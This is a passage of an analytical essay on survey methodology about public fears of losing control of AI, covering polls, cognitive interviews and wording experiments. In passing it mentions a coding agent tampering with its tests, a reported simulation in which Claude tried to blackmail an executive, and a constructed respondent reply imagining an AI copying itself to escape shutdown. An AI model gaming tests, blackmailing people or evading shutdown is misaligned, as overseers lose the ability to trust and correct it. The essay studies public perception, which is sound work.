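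A student in Japan who had been thinking about where to draw the line between their own thinking and the AI's said "it feels like Claude is drawing the line". They added that even this remark didn't feel like their own opinion. Anthropic used the quotation to illustrate its autonomy category, but it could also go under dependence. A hasty coder might even misread it as describing a machine in charge. The software draws the line because the student has stopped deciding, and nothing in the quotation suggests that Claude wants anything.

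Kirstie, a parent in one of the British focus groups, saw dependence as deliberate. She thought the people in charge wanted ordinary people to "become reliant on this technology", and that once this had happened, those in charge would cut corners, stop paying salaries and make more money. Her answer belongs under both dependence and concentrated power, because she describes dependence as a way to concentrate power.

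Many people who worry about dependence may not be thinking of themselves. In Anthropic's survey of nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025, 56% worried at least a little that AI would leave people unable to think for themselves. Only about a fifth of the worried said they would be significantly disrupted if AI became unavailable tomorrow, compared with about a third of those who weren't worried. Anthropic concludes that people mostly anticipate dependence and don't yet experience it. The worry may also put people off using AI, since it was less common among those who used AI at work every day (46%) than among those who never did (62%). Someone who fears dependence but hardly uses AI is probably picturing their children, their colleagues or the country in twenty years.

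### A machine with aims of its own

The clearest description of autonomous goals in Anthropic's published results comes from an American software engineer, who said, "If you build superintelligence without solving alignment, then nobody gets to grow up." This answer is easy to classify because it names a cause and an outcome in the field's vocabulary. Another software engineer, in South Korea, said, "Humanity has never dealt with something smarter than itself." That could express the same worry, but it could also be about jobs or feeling small.

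Moreira and colleagues write in their abstract that "The public fears AI getting out of control", which they contrast with the emphasis on regulation among 100 prominent figures in AI. Yet loss of control isn't among the five most common themes in what the public wrote, which range from jobs, with 144 mentions, to misinformation, with 55. The researchers did use the label "AI becoming uncontrollable", and counted 15 mentions of it among the most fearful white participants. They recorded "AI gaining consciousness" as a separate fear. Because the researchers worded the labels themselves, a reader can't tell how many of the people counted under "uncontrollable" imagined a machine with intentions.

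The phrase "taking over" can be ambiguous even in a full sentence. A respondent in the 2019 survey wrote, "feel we might lose control of our lives if AI takes over". "Takes over" could mean ruling the world, but "our lives" suggests something more like making people's decisions for them. The pollster at the Foundation for American Innovation ends the essay by saying people worry about "who is in control when AI rules the world". Nobody else would be in control if AI literally ruled the world, so the pollster evidently means that AI will be everywhere. Respondents who write that AI will take over the world may mean only that.

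Researchers' descriptions can be just as vague. Cave and colleagues asked about a scenario they called "Uprising", described as "AI might enable computers to become more powerful than us", and 45% of respondents were concerned about it. The description doesn't mention rebellion or computers wanting anything, so someone could agree with it just because a computer can beat them at chess.

The Existential Risk Observatory's open question about extinction doesn't ask how AI would cause it, and its question about how probable extinction is doesn't reveal what participants picture either. The Observatory reports that many gave a number, sometimes a high one, even if they didn't see AI as a threat to humanity's existence at all. In its first study, in December 2022, about 7% of participants named AI when they listed possible causes of extinction, yet the average estimate of the chance that AI would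 cause it within a century was 13.5%. A few very high answers can pull up an average, but it still seems likely that many people gave a probability for an event they had never pictured.

### Why some people expect AI to stay under control

People who dismiss the danger often explain themselves more fully than people who accept it. Rethink Priorities surveyed people about the CAIS warning, a single sentence that asked the world to treat the danger of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. About 31% of respondents disagreed. Those who agreed tended just to repeat that AI was risky, so Rethink Priorities analysed only the answers of those who disagreed.

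Only 8.8% of those who disagreed said AI would be under our control. More common reasons were that other priorities were more important (36%), that AI wouldn't cause extinction (23%), and that it wasn't a threat yet (22%). The 8.8% is roughly 30 people, or under 3% of everyone surveyed. Their answers can illustrate how people reason, but the group is too small to estimate how common each argument is.

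Most of the 30 or so thought control was guaranteed because people make AI. "It will only do as programed," one wrote. Another, who admitted not fully understanding AI, didn't see why the computer running a dangerous system "cannot just be shut off". A third person pointed out that companies already filter illegal and sexual content out of their chatbots' answers, and took this as proof that they control exactly what AI does. A smaller number expected AI to be safe as long as somebody regulated it, which the British focus groups doubted.

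Rethink Priorities thinks many of these answers rest on misunderstandings, and the one about programming certainly does. Engineers train a modern AI system on examples and rewards rather than writing out its behaviour line by line, and it can learn something they didn't intend, like the coding agent that tampers with its tests. The question about switching AI off is a better one. People can usually switch off today's systems, and specialists argue about systems that are capable enough to prevent it or so widely used that nobody dares.

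Another 5% said AI wasn't capable of causing such harm, typically because it isn't conscious or has no feelings. One respondent thought it had no reason to take over "because they don't experience actual emotion". These respondents were arguing against the idea of a machine that becomes conscious and resents its makers. But an AI is misaligned if it pursues an aim nobody intended, which it could do without consciousness or resentment. They may never have considered that possibility, so their answers don't show that they would reject it.

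The warning about extinction from AI doesn't mention a takeover, but several people replied that AI couldn't take over the world, or that "AI take-over scenarios are massively exaggerated". So at least some Americans think of a machine with its own aims when they read the warning, including some who find the idea silly. A poll would not distinguish that disbelief from the view that climate change is more urgent.

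These answers date from 2023, and the ones about timing are now the most outdated. One person felt safe because Siri couldn't reliably take dictation. Someone who has since read about rogue agents would need a different reason to feel safe, but they could still believe that a machine does only what its programmers tell it.

### Films, news and chatbots

Film may shape how people picture AI, but few people mention it. When Cave and colleagues asked how respondents would describe AI to a friend, 25% of the 622 who answered mentioned robots. Only 14 people referred to fiction. Every specific work they named was a film or television series, with six mentions for *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* and two for *The Terminator*. People don't usually cite sources when they talk to a friend, so film may have influenced many more of the robot answers, but the researchers said their numbers were too small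 to tell.

Critics of the CAIS warning were more willing to blame film for other people's views. About 3% of them dismissed the danger as science fiction or suggested that believers had watched too much of it. This is weak evidence about where fears come from, because none of them was describing their own fears.

For *From tools to thieves* (2025), Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues asked Americans for "the best metaphor for how AI works" and collected nearly 12,000 usable answers between May 2023 and August 2024. They used software to group similar answers, then refined the groups by hand. The most common metaphors were a tool and a brain (10% each), followed by a search engine (9%). Robots, including the Terminator, made up 8%. Another 4% of answers were a genie or another mystical being, 1% a god and 0.5% a thief.

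Few of these metaphors suggest losing control. The closest is a group (2%) that the researchers describe as a lifeform that grows, "potentially beyond human control", but the examples are a plant and a tree of knowledge. Among the animals (also 2%), one person chose a tame wolf, "really cool" but potentially dangerous, and another compared AI to a gentle dog that might suddenly bite. However, the question was about how AI works, so people had no particular reason to mention danger, and someone who thinks of AI as a calculator can still be afraid of who owns it.

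During Cheng and colleagues' study, the share of human-like metaphors for AI rose by 34%. They used a language model to estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit each metaphor better than "it". More people compared AI to a teacher, a friend or an assistant, and fewer to a computer or a search engine. The researchers also report that metaphors became 41% warmer. That measure looks crude for single answers, since it rated "Shoddy thief" as warm, though such errors may matter less across thousands of answers. A human-like AI is presumably easier to imagine with aims of its own, but the metaphors that became more popular were mostly friendly. By the end of 2025, according to *What the UK public thinks about AI*, British people were comparing AI to brains, machines, monsters and fakes, and only the monsters obviously suggest something out of control.

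News can change what people picture within minutes. In the Existential Risk Observatory's *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication*, Alexia Georgiadis asked 500 Americans and Dutch people to list possible causes of extinction before and after they read an article or watched a video about the danger from AI. On average, 40% added AI or moved it up their list, with a range of 26% to 64% depending on the article or video. The Observatory's *AI X-risk in the News* describes a second round with 350 Americans in April 2023, in which the figure was about 30% for two Fox News items and 52% for one from The Economist.

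Only 50 people saw each item, so small differences between outlets mean nothing. The experiments also had no comparison group that read about something else, and participants who had just watched a video about AI wiping out humanity could guess which answer the researchers wanted. The results show that one news story is enough to make people mention AI, at least for a few minutes, but not that it changes their beliefs for long. People polled during a week of headlines about rogue agents may repeat what they just read.

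Using chatbots seems to give people different pictures. Among Anthropic's interviewees, those who complained about unreliable answers had mostly experienced them, while those who worried about losing their livelihoods were mostly looking ahead. More generally, Anthropic found that people spoke from experience about personal and immediate effects and speculated about distant ones. In its earlier interviews with 1,250 professionals, most topics drew positive comments, and the more pessimistic ones included AI in education, the displacement of artists, and security. Someone who uses AI all day will therefore have seen plenty of malfunctions and a few cases of dependence, but most people still have to rely on the news, films or their imagination to picture a machine with aims of its own.

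## What have cognitive interviews shown about these questions?

Nobody seems to have published a study of how people understand survey questions about losing control of AI. Six searches of the web and an archive of research preprints found none, though they didn't cover PubMed (a database of medical research) or the documentation of the European Social Survey. Gallup came closest, testing more general questions about AI in 48 interviews. Many interviewees took "AI" to mean chatbots, which would change what losing control of it means.

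### How an interview works

Cognitive interviewing means asking respondents how they understood a survey question and how they reached their answer. It dates from the 1980s, when survey researchers borrowed from cognitive psychology to study why people give inaccurate answers. Cibelli Hibben and de Jong write that some interviewers ask people to think aloud while they answer, while others wait for the answer and then ask follow-up questions called probes, often scripted in advance. A probe can target any of the four steps of answering. The US National Center for Health Statistics suggests "What do you think this term means?" to check comprehension and "How sure are you about that?" to check judgment.

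An interview lasts about an hour, so researchers usually test only the questions that worry them most. Cibelli Hibben and de Jong recommend at least two rounds, typically of 5 to 15 interviews each, so that the second can test any new wording. Researchers choose participants who differ from one another, not a representative sample. For a question about losing control of AI, they might interview a programmer who runs AI agents all day and a pensioner who has never used a chatbot.

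Researchers summarise each interview, then compare how different people and groups read each phrase. Suppose programmers take "control" to mean shutting a system down, while pensioners take it to mean regulation. If a poll found pensioners more worried than programmers, the two groups would have been answering different questions.

Interviews are good for discovering how people read a question but bad for measuring how common each reading is. If one person in ten reads it a particular way, a random sample of 15 people has a 79% chance of including at least one person who does, and a sample of five has a 41% chance. But if three of the 15 read it that way, we still know very little about the share of the population that does.

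### Asking straight after the question

Researchers can count how many people interpret a question each way by putting a probe in the survey itself. After the respondent ticks an answer, the next screen shows the question "What did you have in mind?" above an empty box. This is called online probing or web probing, and *Cognitive Pretesting*, a guide for survey researchers, covers it alongside cognitive interviewing. Thousands of people can answer the probe, but researchers can't ask them to explain unclear replies.

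Second Raven's *What Do People Really Think About AI?* describes a test of an AI interviewer on 500 American adults in October 2025. Respondents first said whether they agreed that products and services using AI "have more benefits than drawbacks", a statement borrowed from the pollster Ipsos. Half agreed and 20% disagreed. The AI interviewer then asked what they had been picturing. Most had thought of tools like ChatGPT, and others of search algorithms, fitness trackers or medical tools.

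People's answers depended more on which effects of AI they considered than on which AI they pictured. About 36% considered effects on society, such as lost jobs or surveillance, and of these, 31% agreed with the statement and 39% disagreed. Among those who considered only effects on individuals, 62% agreed and 10% disagreed.

Second Raven concludes that what people were thinking about entirely determined their answers, which goes too far. The interviewer asked for explanations after people had answered, so someone who already disliked AI might have mentioned job losses to justify that dislike. Still, the overall 50% combines two groups with very different opinions, which a single tick box would have hidden.

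Researchers are still working out how well AI can interview people. *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (2025) describes an experiment on how AI follow-up questions affect the quality of answers about the economy, news sources and occupations. In *Exploring LLMs for Automated Generation and Adaptation of Questionnaires* (2025), a language model adapts a list of standard probes to the conversation. It can then follow up on unclear answers, but people no longer get identical questions, so their replies are harder to compare.

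Open questions may also make people quit a survey. According to Ipsos' *Public Attitudes to Science Survey 2025* (2026), people who abandoned the online survey mainly left at the first set of questions, which asked for three words that came to mind about science or a related subject. Some would probably have left whatever the first questions were.

Others may use a chatbot to write their answers. In a 2023 survey with open questions about AI's benefits and risks, Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues discarded 12 of 300 responses because they judged them to be AI-generated or copied from the internet (*Surveys Considered Harmful?*, 2024). The share could easily be higher now.

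### What Pew learned about "democracy"

Cognitive interviews can reveal problems with questions that look clear. Pew Research Center's *Using cognitive interviewing to design survey questions about democracy* describes tests in Australia and the United Kingdom of a question about whether any political party was "a threat to our nation's democracy". Pew wanted to measure hostility towards rival parties, and the question had worked well in the United States. But interviewees took the phrase to mean going against the will of the people, or changing the electoral process to keep a party in power. Very few thought any party in their country was a threat in that sense, so someone could be hostile to a party and still answer no.

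In later interviews, Pew asked about threats to the nation's "long-term success" instead. People found this more concrete and talked about parties that would take the country in the wrong direction. But some of the parties they named were small, and most people trusted the political system to keep such parties out of power. They were describing a threat they didn't expect to come true. Someone who says that AI threatens human survival could likewise mean that human extinction would be terrible, without expecting it to happen.

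Pew also asked whether it was acceptable for a leader to ban protests in the capital, and nearly everyone said it was acceptable in rare circumstances. Many people were thinking of the coronavirus pandemic, when both countries had restricted gatherings of any kind, so their answers may not have reflected a weak commitment to the right to protest. Pew decided that reporting the result would be misleading because it couldn't tell what people would have said without the pandemic.

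Pollsters who ask about AI while rogue agents are in the headlines could face the same problem. An interviewer could detect it by asking respondents what came to mind.

### What Gallup learned about "AI"

Lau and Nugroho's *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* describes the published test that comes closest to testing a question about loss of control. Gallup was preparing questions for a poll in more than 140 countries. In November and December 2025, local interviewers tested drafts on 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom, including some who didn't use AI.

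When interviewers asked what AI meant, people generally mentioned chatbots, and often left out search tools, smart home devices and the systems businesses use to make predictions. Some South Africans called any AI "ChatGPT". Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is* (2026) found that American adults also most often thought of chatbots first, while 8% thought first of robots or science fiction.

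Many people may therefore take a question about humans losing control of AI to be about ChatGPT. Someone who pictures an app on their phone might find it absurd that nobody could turn it off. Someone else might think "losing control" means that they can't stop using it. Both understand every word of the question, but they aren't thinking about the systems that worry specialists.

Gallup tried explaining that AI lets computers do things that usually require human thinking, but this confused people more than it helped. The final definition lists common uses, such as writing text and creating images, and names tools that people in each country know. That probably works well for questions about using AI, but it might make matters worse for questions about losing control of AI, because it ties "AI" even more firmly to chatbots. People could then give consistent answers about the wrong kind of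 system.

People also resisted being asked whether AI made them "more hopeful or more worried" about the future. A woman in India said she was "70% hopeful and 30% worried". A British participant wasn't worried personally but worried about jobs, especially for people early in their careers. Gallup replaced the question with separate yes-or-no questions about different feelings. Pollsters who ask how "concerned" people are about AI also don't specify whether respondents should answer for themselves or for everyone else.

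One South African felt proud of ChatGPT, which he called his company's fifteenth employee, but also said, "This thing is gonna kill us". He explained that it would know how people think, and therefore their weaknesses, and that it had all their personal information. The remark about weaknesses sounds like fear of a machine with aims of its own, but the one about personal information could equally be about privacy or about criminals who exploit the data a chatbot holds. Gallup's summary doesn't show which he meant, and interviewers would need to ask at least one more question to find out.

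Gallup also wanted to know whether people who had heard of AI but didn't use it could say anything meaningful about it. Many gave thoughtful answers, and one in India explained that AI tools improve with more training data. This is some evidence against dismissing non-users' answers as non-attitudes. But people who agree to be interviewed about AI may have more to say than most, and it is easier to have a view on today's chatbots than on systems that don't exist yet. Gallup plans to keep checking how well non-users understand the questions.

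### Other tests of AI surveys

Academic researchers seldom report testing their questions about AI. Tahaei and colleagues reviewed 44 papers with public surveys on AI and found no mention in 38 of them of testing materials before collecting data. Some of those researchers may have run tests without reporting them, and the review didn't cover polling organisations such as Pew or Gallup.

For their survey, Tahaei and colleagues consulted five experts, discussed the questions with people from countries the team didn't know well, and ran two small pilots with 11 participants in total. Two questions asked people to write down a story they had heard about AI's benefits or risks. The team learned that in Japan "stories" could mean either factual events or gossip. A respondent who passes on a rumour about an AI escaping from its makers may not believe it, so counting such stories as fears could overstate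 concern.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* reports a survey of 3,513 residents of Britain, run with the Alan Turing Institute in late 2024. Its methodology section doesn't mention cognitive interviews, but it refers readers to a technical report for more detail on the survey's design. Respondents saw a definition of AI as technology for tasks "commonly thought to require human reasoning and logic", which resembles the abstract definition that confused Gallup's participants. The definition adds that AI can sometimes act without human direction, which could prompt people to think about loss of control. The institutes then asked about eight specific uses, including driverless cars and cancer scans, so respondents had to guess less about what "AI" covered.

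The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2026) surveyed 30,698 people and found that 74% were concerned that AI might produce inaccurate information. It also leaves the full details of its methods to a separate technical report. The UK government does sometimes publish test results for individual questions. Its *Community Engagement Survey 2025-26 Cognitive Testing Findings* (2025) reports that participants generally found an introduction about feeling "connected" to other people clear, but said they could interpret the word in different ways. Similar findings on how people interpret "control" would be more useful than another poll.

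Some researchers try to prevent misreadings by wording questions carefully. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports on the AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which used the phrase "robots/AIs" to make its questions clear and kept definitions as simple as possible. Few Americans think first of robots when they hear "AI", so the phrase might lead someone who would otherwise have pictured ChatGPT to imagine a machine with a body.

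*The German Artificial Intelligence Experience and Attitude Survey (AIEAS)* (Gnambs, Griese and Zinn, 2026) avoids the problem by describing particular applications in work, healthcare and education. A pollster could likewise describe a system that resists shutdown. The answers would then be about the right kind of system, but they wouldn't show whether people had imagined such a system before.

When YouGov asked people how concerned they were that AI might end the human race, 46% said they were very or somewhat concerned. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities pointed out that "concerned" was ambiguous, because besides weighing likelihood and severity, people might have reported how anxious they felt. In its own poll, it asked 2,444 American adults how much they worried in daily life about AI's negative effects, and estimated that 72% worried only a little or not at all.

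Rethink Priorities also wanted to be sure that its questions weren't collecting "pseudo-opinions" (non-attitudes), and announced a project to study how people thought about the questions. Its later analysis helps explain why people rejected the CAIS warning on extinction. But those people were responding to a statement they could agree or disagree with, so the analysis can't settle what people mean when they tell a pollster they are concerned.

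### A worked example

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, a New York University study (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), asked participants how far they agreed that once AI systems are sufficiently advanced, "humans may no longer be able to turn them off". This statement is worth testing. It looks less ambiguous than a question about "control" because it specifies what people would be unable to do.

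The following interview is constructed, including all the replies. After the respondent has chosen an answer, the interviewer asks:

1. Could you tell me in your own words what the statement says?
2. What kind of AI, if any, were you thinking of?
3. Who, if anyone, did you imagine trying to turn it off?
4. What, if anything, did you imagine happening when they tried?
5. How did you choose that answer over the others?

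The fourth question does most of the work. Suppose six people all chose "agree" and then gave these replies to it:

| Constructed reply | Scenario |
|---|---|
| "They'd press the button and it would just freeze, like our tills do." | Malfunction |
| "Some gang would be running it from abroad, and they'd keep it going." | Misuse |
| "The company could switch it off, but it's making billions, so who's going to force them?" | Concentrated power |
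| "They'd still be arguing about a law for it when it was already everywhere." | Failure to govern |
| "They could do it, but then the hospitals would stop working." | Dependence |
| "It would see them coming and copy itself somewhere else." | Autonomous goals |

Only the last person describes an AI system that resists. The two who mentioned the company and the hospitals think somebody could turn the system off. They still agreed with the statement because they took "able to" to include whether anyone would dare or choose to.

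Answers to the other questions can change how a researcher classifies a reply. "It wouldn't let them" may refer to an AI with autonomous goals, but it describes a malfunction if the respondent was thinking of a parking app that keeps crashing when they try to close it, and dependence if they imagined trying to give up a chatbot they talk to every night. When a reply is still ambiguous, the interviewer can say "Tell me more about that" without suggesting an answer.

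The fifth question can show that a respondent had no scenario in mind. One might say, "Well, it says 'may', and anything may happen." Another might admit that the statement just sounded right. The researcher should record both as having nothing particular in mind, even if they describe a robot uprising when pressed.

Interviewing people who disagree would also be useful. Someone who says "You just close it" may have been thinking of a chatbot on their phone, and might answer differently about an agent that can copy itself to other computers.

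### Can people say what they were thinking?

People spend a few seconds on a survey question and may not remember what went through their minds, if anything did. When an interviewer asks them to explain their answer, they may invent a sensible reason and believe it. Thinking aloud reduces this problem because people speak while they are still deciding, but it also makes them decide more carefully than usual.

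Cibelli Hibben and de Jong warn that participants in cognitive interviews are likely to think harder than ordinary respondents and very unlikely to give up, particularly if they are paid. Interviews about losing control of AI could therefore overstate how many people have a definite scenario in mind. Someone who describes runaway agents in an hour-long interview might have ticked "somewhat concerned" on a survey at home without thinking of any particular scenario.

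A badly worded probe can also suggest a scenario the respondent hadn't imagined. If an interviewer asks, "Were you thinking of an AI with goals of its own?", some people will say yes because it sounds like the right answer. "What did you imagine happening?" is better but still assumes that they imagined something, which is why the questions above include "if any" and "if anything".

Even a neutral probe can affect later answers, because people then know they may have to explain themselves. A pollster can check for this by showing the probe to a random half of the sample and comparing how the two halves answer later questions.

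## How much does the wording change the answer?

In April 2023, YouGov asked Americans twice in about a week how concerned they were that AI would end the human race. The second survey changed almost everything around the question, but 46% were very or somewhat concerned both times. When YouGov let people pick up to three likely causes of extinction from a list in 2025, only 16% picked AI. Answers can therefore stay the same when the rest of the questionnaire changes and still depend heavily on the question's format. For questions about losing control of AI, the change that matters most is naming the scenario in the question, but nobody appears to have tested it.

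### The poll YouGov ran again

YouGov (2023) first put the question to 20,810 adults on 3 April, after two other questions about AI. One was about how likely AI was to overtake human intelligence. The other was about a pause in some AI development and included a quotation about fears of "profound risks to society and humanity". Reading that phrase might have made respondents more concerned than usual.

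After feedback in the press and on social media, YouGov ran a second poll of 1,000 adult citizens from 7 to 11 April. It dropped the question about intelligence and moved the one about a pause to the end. YouGov first asked people how likely humanity was to end within various periods, and how concerned they were about that, whatever the cause. People then considered nine possible causes, including AI, and could call any of them impossible. The 10% who called extinction from AI impossible weren't asked how concerned they were about it. The results were almost identical, with 18% very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned, compared with 19% and 27% in the first poll.

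This is reassuring, but YouGov made all the changes at once, and some could have cancelled each other out. Removing the alarming introduction may have lowered concern about AI, while going through a list of catastrophes may have raised it.

In the second poll, only 43% were concerned about the human race ending from any cause, while 46% were concerned about AI ending it and 66% about nuclear weapons ending it. Anyone who worries that nuclear weapons will end the human race should also worry that the human race will end. YouGov calls this an example of the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a specific event to be more probable than a broader one that includes it. The three-point gap for AI could be chance, but the gap for nuclear weapons is much too large. The order of the questions may explain part of the difference, because people answered the general question before YouGov had reminded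 them of any particular danger. In another YouGov survey, 41% were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, which is no higher than the usual figure for AI alone.

A quarter of the people in the second poll were at least somewhat concerned about an alien invasion ending humanity, and one in ten were concerned about all nine causes. So some of the 46% who were concerned about AI would say they were concerned about almost any way for humanity to end. But subtracting the 25% from the 46% wouldn't show how many people are really concerned about AI, since someone who worries about aliens can also sincerely worry about AI.

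In the second poll, YouGov ran one split-ballot experiment, giving randomly chosen groups different wordings of a question about a six-month pause in some AI development. Support for a pause was 57% when the question included no arguments, 61% when it mentioned the technology leaders who had called for one, and 60% when it also mentioned their critics. YouGov concluded that the wording had little effect. But with about 333 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of around 11 points, so it could easily have missed a five-point effect.

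The wording that got 61% had got 69% in the first poll. That eight-point gap is probably too large to be chance, so the date, the order of the questions or the slightly different population must have mattered. The gap is also larger than the differences between three wordings within a single poll.

YouGov has kept using the question about the end of the human race. In November 2023, 43% were concerned, and the figure has stayed between 37% and 45% since then, through three years of news about AI. The other recent polls about extinction, each with its own wording, differ from one another by far more than that.

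### Likelihood and severity

YouGov asks people "How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility" that AI will end the human race. Someone who puts the chance at one in ten thousand might reasonably say they are very concerned, since with about eight billion people alive, that averages out to 800,000 deaths. Someone else might put the chance at one in five but say they aren't very concerned, because they expect it to happen long after their own death.

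The second poll of April 2023 also asked how likely each cause was to end humanity. For AI, 44% said this was at least somewhat likely and 46% were concerned about it. For an act of God, 62% said it was at least somewhat likely but only 42% were concerned, presumably because some religious people expect the end of the world without dreading it. The two AI figures may be close by coincidence, because the people who think extinction from AI is likely aren't necessarily the ones who are concerned about it.

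People can rank dangers differently when asked about likelihood than when asked about impact. For a 2019 report, GovAI, an AI policy research centre, asked Americans to rate both for 15 global risks. Weapons of mass destruction came near the bottom for likelihood, with an average of 49%, but first for impact. Harmful consequences of AI tied for the lowest likelihood, at 45%, and had the second-lowest impact. A single question about concern would not have shown that people rated weapons of mass destruction as much worse than AI but hardly more likely to cause harm.

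*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) includes a questionnaire that does the same for extinction. People first use a slider to give the likelihood "that in the next decade or two AI leads to human extinction". They then use a second slider, from negligible to catastrophic, to answer "How impactful do you think human extinction might be for society?" The second question stops people from using the first slider to express how bad extinction would be, though it sounds absurd because extinction would leave no society. A bigger weakness is that both sliders start at zero, which may lower people's answers.

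Asking for a probability also creates a problem, because few people have practice with very small ones. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a survey of AI researchers, describes an extreme case from a study by Karger and colleagues. College graduates estimated the risk from AI to be nearly a million times lower when they first saw example odds for improbable events than when they gave a percentage. Someone who types "2%" may mean only that extinction from AI is very unlikely.

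### Rating a danger and picking it from a list

In June 2025, 43% of Americans told YouGov they were concerned about AI ending the human race. Two months later, YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked 1,128 people which of 11 named dangers were most likely to cause human extinction, and let them choose up to three. The table compares those choices with the ratings from the April 2023 poll, in which people rated the longest list of causes.

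| Cause of extinction | Very or somewhat concerned, April 2023 | Picked among up to three, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons or nuclear war | 66% | 55% |
| A pandemic | 53% | 26% |
| Climate change | 52% | 34% |
| AI (in 2025, "Robots / artificial intelligence") | 46% | 16% |
| An asteroid | 37% | 22% |
| An alien invasion | 25% | 2% |

More people rated AI as a concern than rated an asteroid as one, but when people could pick no more than three dangers, more picked the asteroid than AI, and almost no one picked aliens. People can rate every danger as a concern, but a limit of three makes them leave some out.

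The limit can't be the whole explanation. People who gave an answer picked about 2.3 causes on average, so at least a third of them had a choice left over and didn't use it for AI. The two questions also measure different things. Someone who thinks extinction from AI is unlikely but horrifying can be very concerned about it and still leave AI off a list of the *most likely* causes.

An empty box tends to produce an even lower figure for AI than a list does, as Rethink Priorities found in Britain.

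Some differences between groups are similar in both question formats. In 2023, Americans under 30 were twice as likely as those aged 65 or over to be concerned about AI ending humanity (60% to 30%), and in 2025 they were about twice as likely to pick AI (21% to 11%). Political differences seem less stable. In August 2025, 18% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats picked AI, but Democrats were more likely to be concerned about technology ending the human race (46% to 37%). The difference in picks is small enough to be due to chance. If it is real, climate change may explain it, because 56% of Democrats used one of their choices on climate change and only 12% of Republicans did.

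Asking people to pick can also group together those with quite different worries. In the poll that Jain reports, 6% of voters put AI among their top two issues, but only about 2% both did so and thought that extinction from AI was likely. The rest of the 6% were presumably thinking of jobs or something else. A forced choice, such as the one between the economy and human control, makes these worries even harder to separate because each person can pick only one option.

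A high rating shows that people find an idea worrying once a pollster raises it, but asking them to pick from several worries is a better guide to whether it matters to them as much as the others.

### Does it matter if AI "thinks"?

Critics of AI companies often object to human-like descriptions of AI, such as "the model thinks", partly because such wording might feed fears about what AI can do. Hou and colleagues tested whether it does, in one of the few experiments to measure worry about losing control of AI with several questions.

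The team recruited 900 Americans with no background in computer science and randomly assigned each to read one of five sets of articles, seven or eight pages long. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading, and the team kept the 815 who correctly answered at least seven of nine questions about the articles. Two sets were about large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and two were about recommendation systems, which suggest films or products. For each subject, one set used human-like language and the other gave the same content in neutral language. For instance, the human-like version states that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", while the neutral version states that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them".

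The fifth set, which 97 people read, warned of catastrophe. It included an article about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and Anthropic's account of a simulation in which Claude tried to blackmail an executive. Its purpose was to check whether half an hour of reading could change people's views at all.

Before reading, participants said how far they agreed with three statements on loss of control:

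- "AI systems are able to influence people's opinions and decisions."
- "Humans may become overly reliant on AI systems for important decisions."
- As AI becomes more advanced, it may become harder for humans to override it.

Afterwards they rated three different ones:

- AI may increasingly act in ways that nobody fully understands.
- Future AI may develop in harmful ways, and humans may be unable to control the harm.
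- Once AI is sufficiently advanced, humans may no longer be able to turn it off.

These statements are broad. The one about reliance describes dependence, and someone could agree with the one about influence because of an advert. Five of the six use the word "may", which makes them easy to accept. An instruction told participants that "AI system" meant the behaviour of the system, not the intentions or decisions of developers and operators. In principle, this rules out misuse and concentrated power. But every participant saw the instruction, so the experiment can't show whether it changed how people read the statements.

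Human-like language made almost no difference. On a five-point scale, average agreement fell by 0.52 points among people who read human-like descriptions and by 0.55 among those who read neutral ones.

### Reading the Bayes factors

An ordinary significance test can't distinguish between good evidence of no effect and too little evidence to tell, so Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors. A Bayes factor compares how probable the results would be under two hypotheses, here that human-like language has no effect and that it has some effect. If the results are equally probable under both, the factor is 1 and the results favor neither hypothesis. The team treated factors up to 3 as inconclusive, above 3 as moderate evidence and above 10 as strong.

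When the team combined both subjects, the Bayes factor for the loss-of-control statements was 7.14 in favour of human-like language having no effect. Someone who had considered an effect and no effect equally likely should now be about 88% confident that there is none (7.14 ÷ 8.14 ≈ 0.88). For language models alone, the factor was only 1.94, which would make the same person about 66% confident. That is inconclusive, and language models are what most people think of when they hear "AI".

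The result also depends on how large an effect the team expected. They assumed that any effect was probably around half a point or less on the five-point scale. Assuming a smaller effect weakened the evidence against it. For recommendation systems, halving the expected size reduced the factor from 4.88 to 2.58, below the team's threshold. The experiment is therefore decent evidence against a large immediate effect, but not against a small one. It also didn't test the effect of reading for years about machines that "think" and "want".

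The other outcomes included who is to blame for harm and whether AI will replace doctors and teachers. The combined results favoured no effect of wording on any of them except one, for which the results were inconclusive.

### What the warnings did

Reading the warnings clearly gave people a darker view of AI's effect on society (a Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change) and less confidence in safety testing (a Bayes factor of 37). The evidence on loss of control was inconclusive, and average agreement fell slightly, by 0.14 points. A real drop in worry would be surprising, since the warnings described an AI that resorts to blackmail.

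Agreement fell in all five groups, probably because the second three statements are harder to agree with than the first three. It is easier to accept that people may rely too much on AI than that nobody will be able to turn it off. The study used different statements to avoid repetition, but this makes the change from before to after almost impossible to interpret on its own. The question about AI's effect on society, where the warnings had their clearest effect, was the same both times.

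Comparing the groups avoids this problem, because everyone answered the same statements and all five groups started at nearly the same level. Agreement fell by 0.14 points after the warnings, by an average of 0.35 after the articles about language models, and by 0.72 after those about recommendation systems. Readers of the warnings ended up more worried about control than the other groups. The margin of error for these comparisons is about 0.2 points, by a rough calculation from the published p-values. The gap between the warnings and the language-model articles is only just larger than that margin, but the gap between the warnings and the recommendation articles is about three times the margin.

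The difference between the two neutral subjects may matter more to pollsters. People who had just read about language models agreed more with the loss-of-control statements than people who had just read about film recommendations. The gap was 0.37 points, about twelve times the difference that human-like language made. Hou and colleagues were testing something else, but the pattern suggests answers about control depend on which kind of AI people have in mind.

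The warnings may also have affected how people wrote about AI. Participants described a picture of a chatbot conversation before and after reading, and those who read the warnings described the chatbot in more human terms the second time. The paper calls this strong evidence, but the Bayes factor was 2.7, which is inconclusive by the team's own standard.

### Naming the failure to control AI

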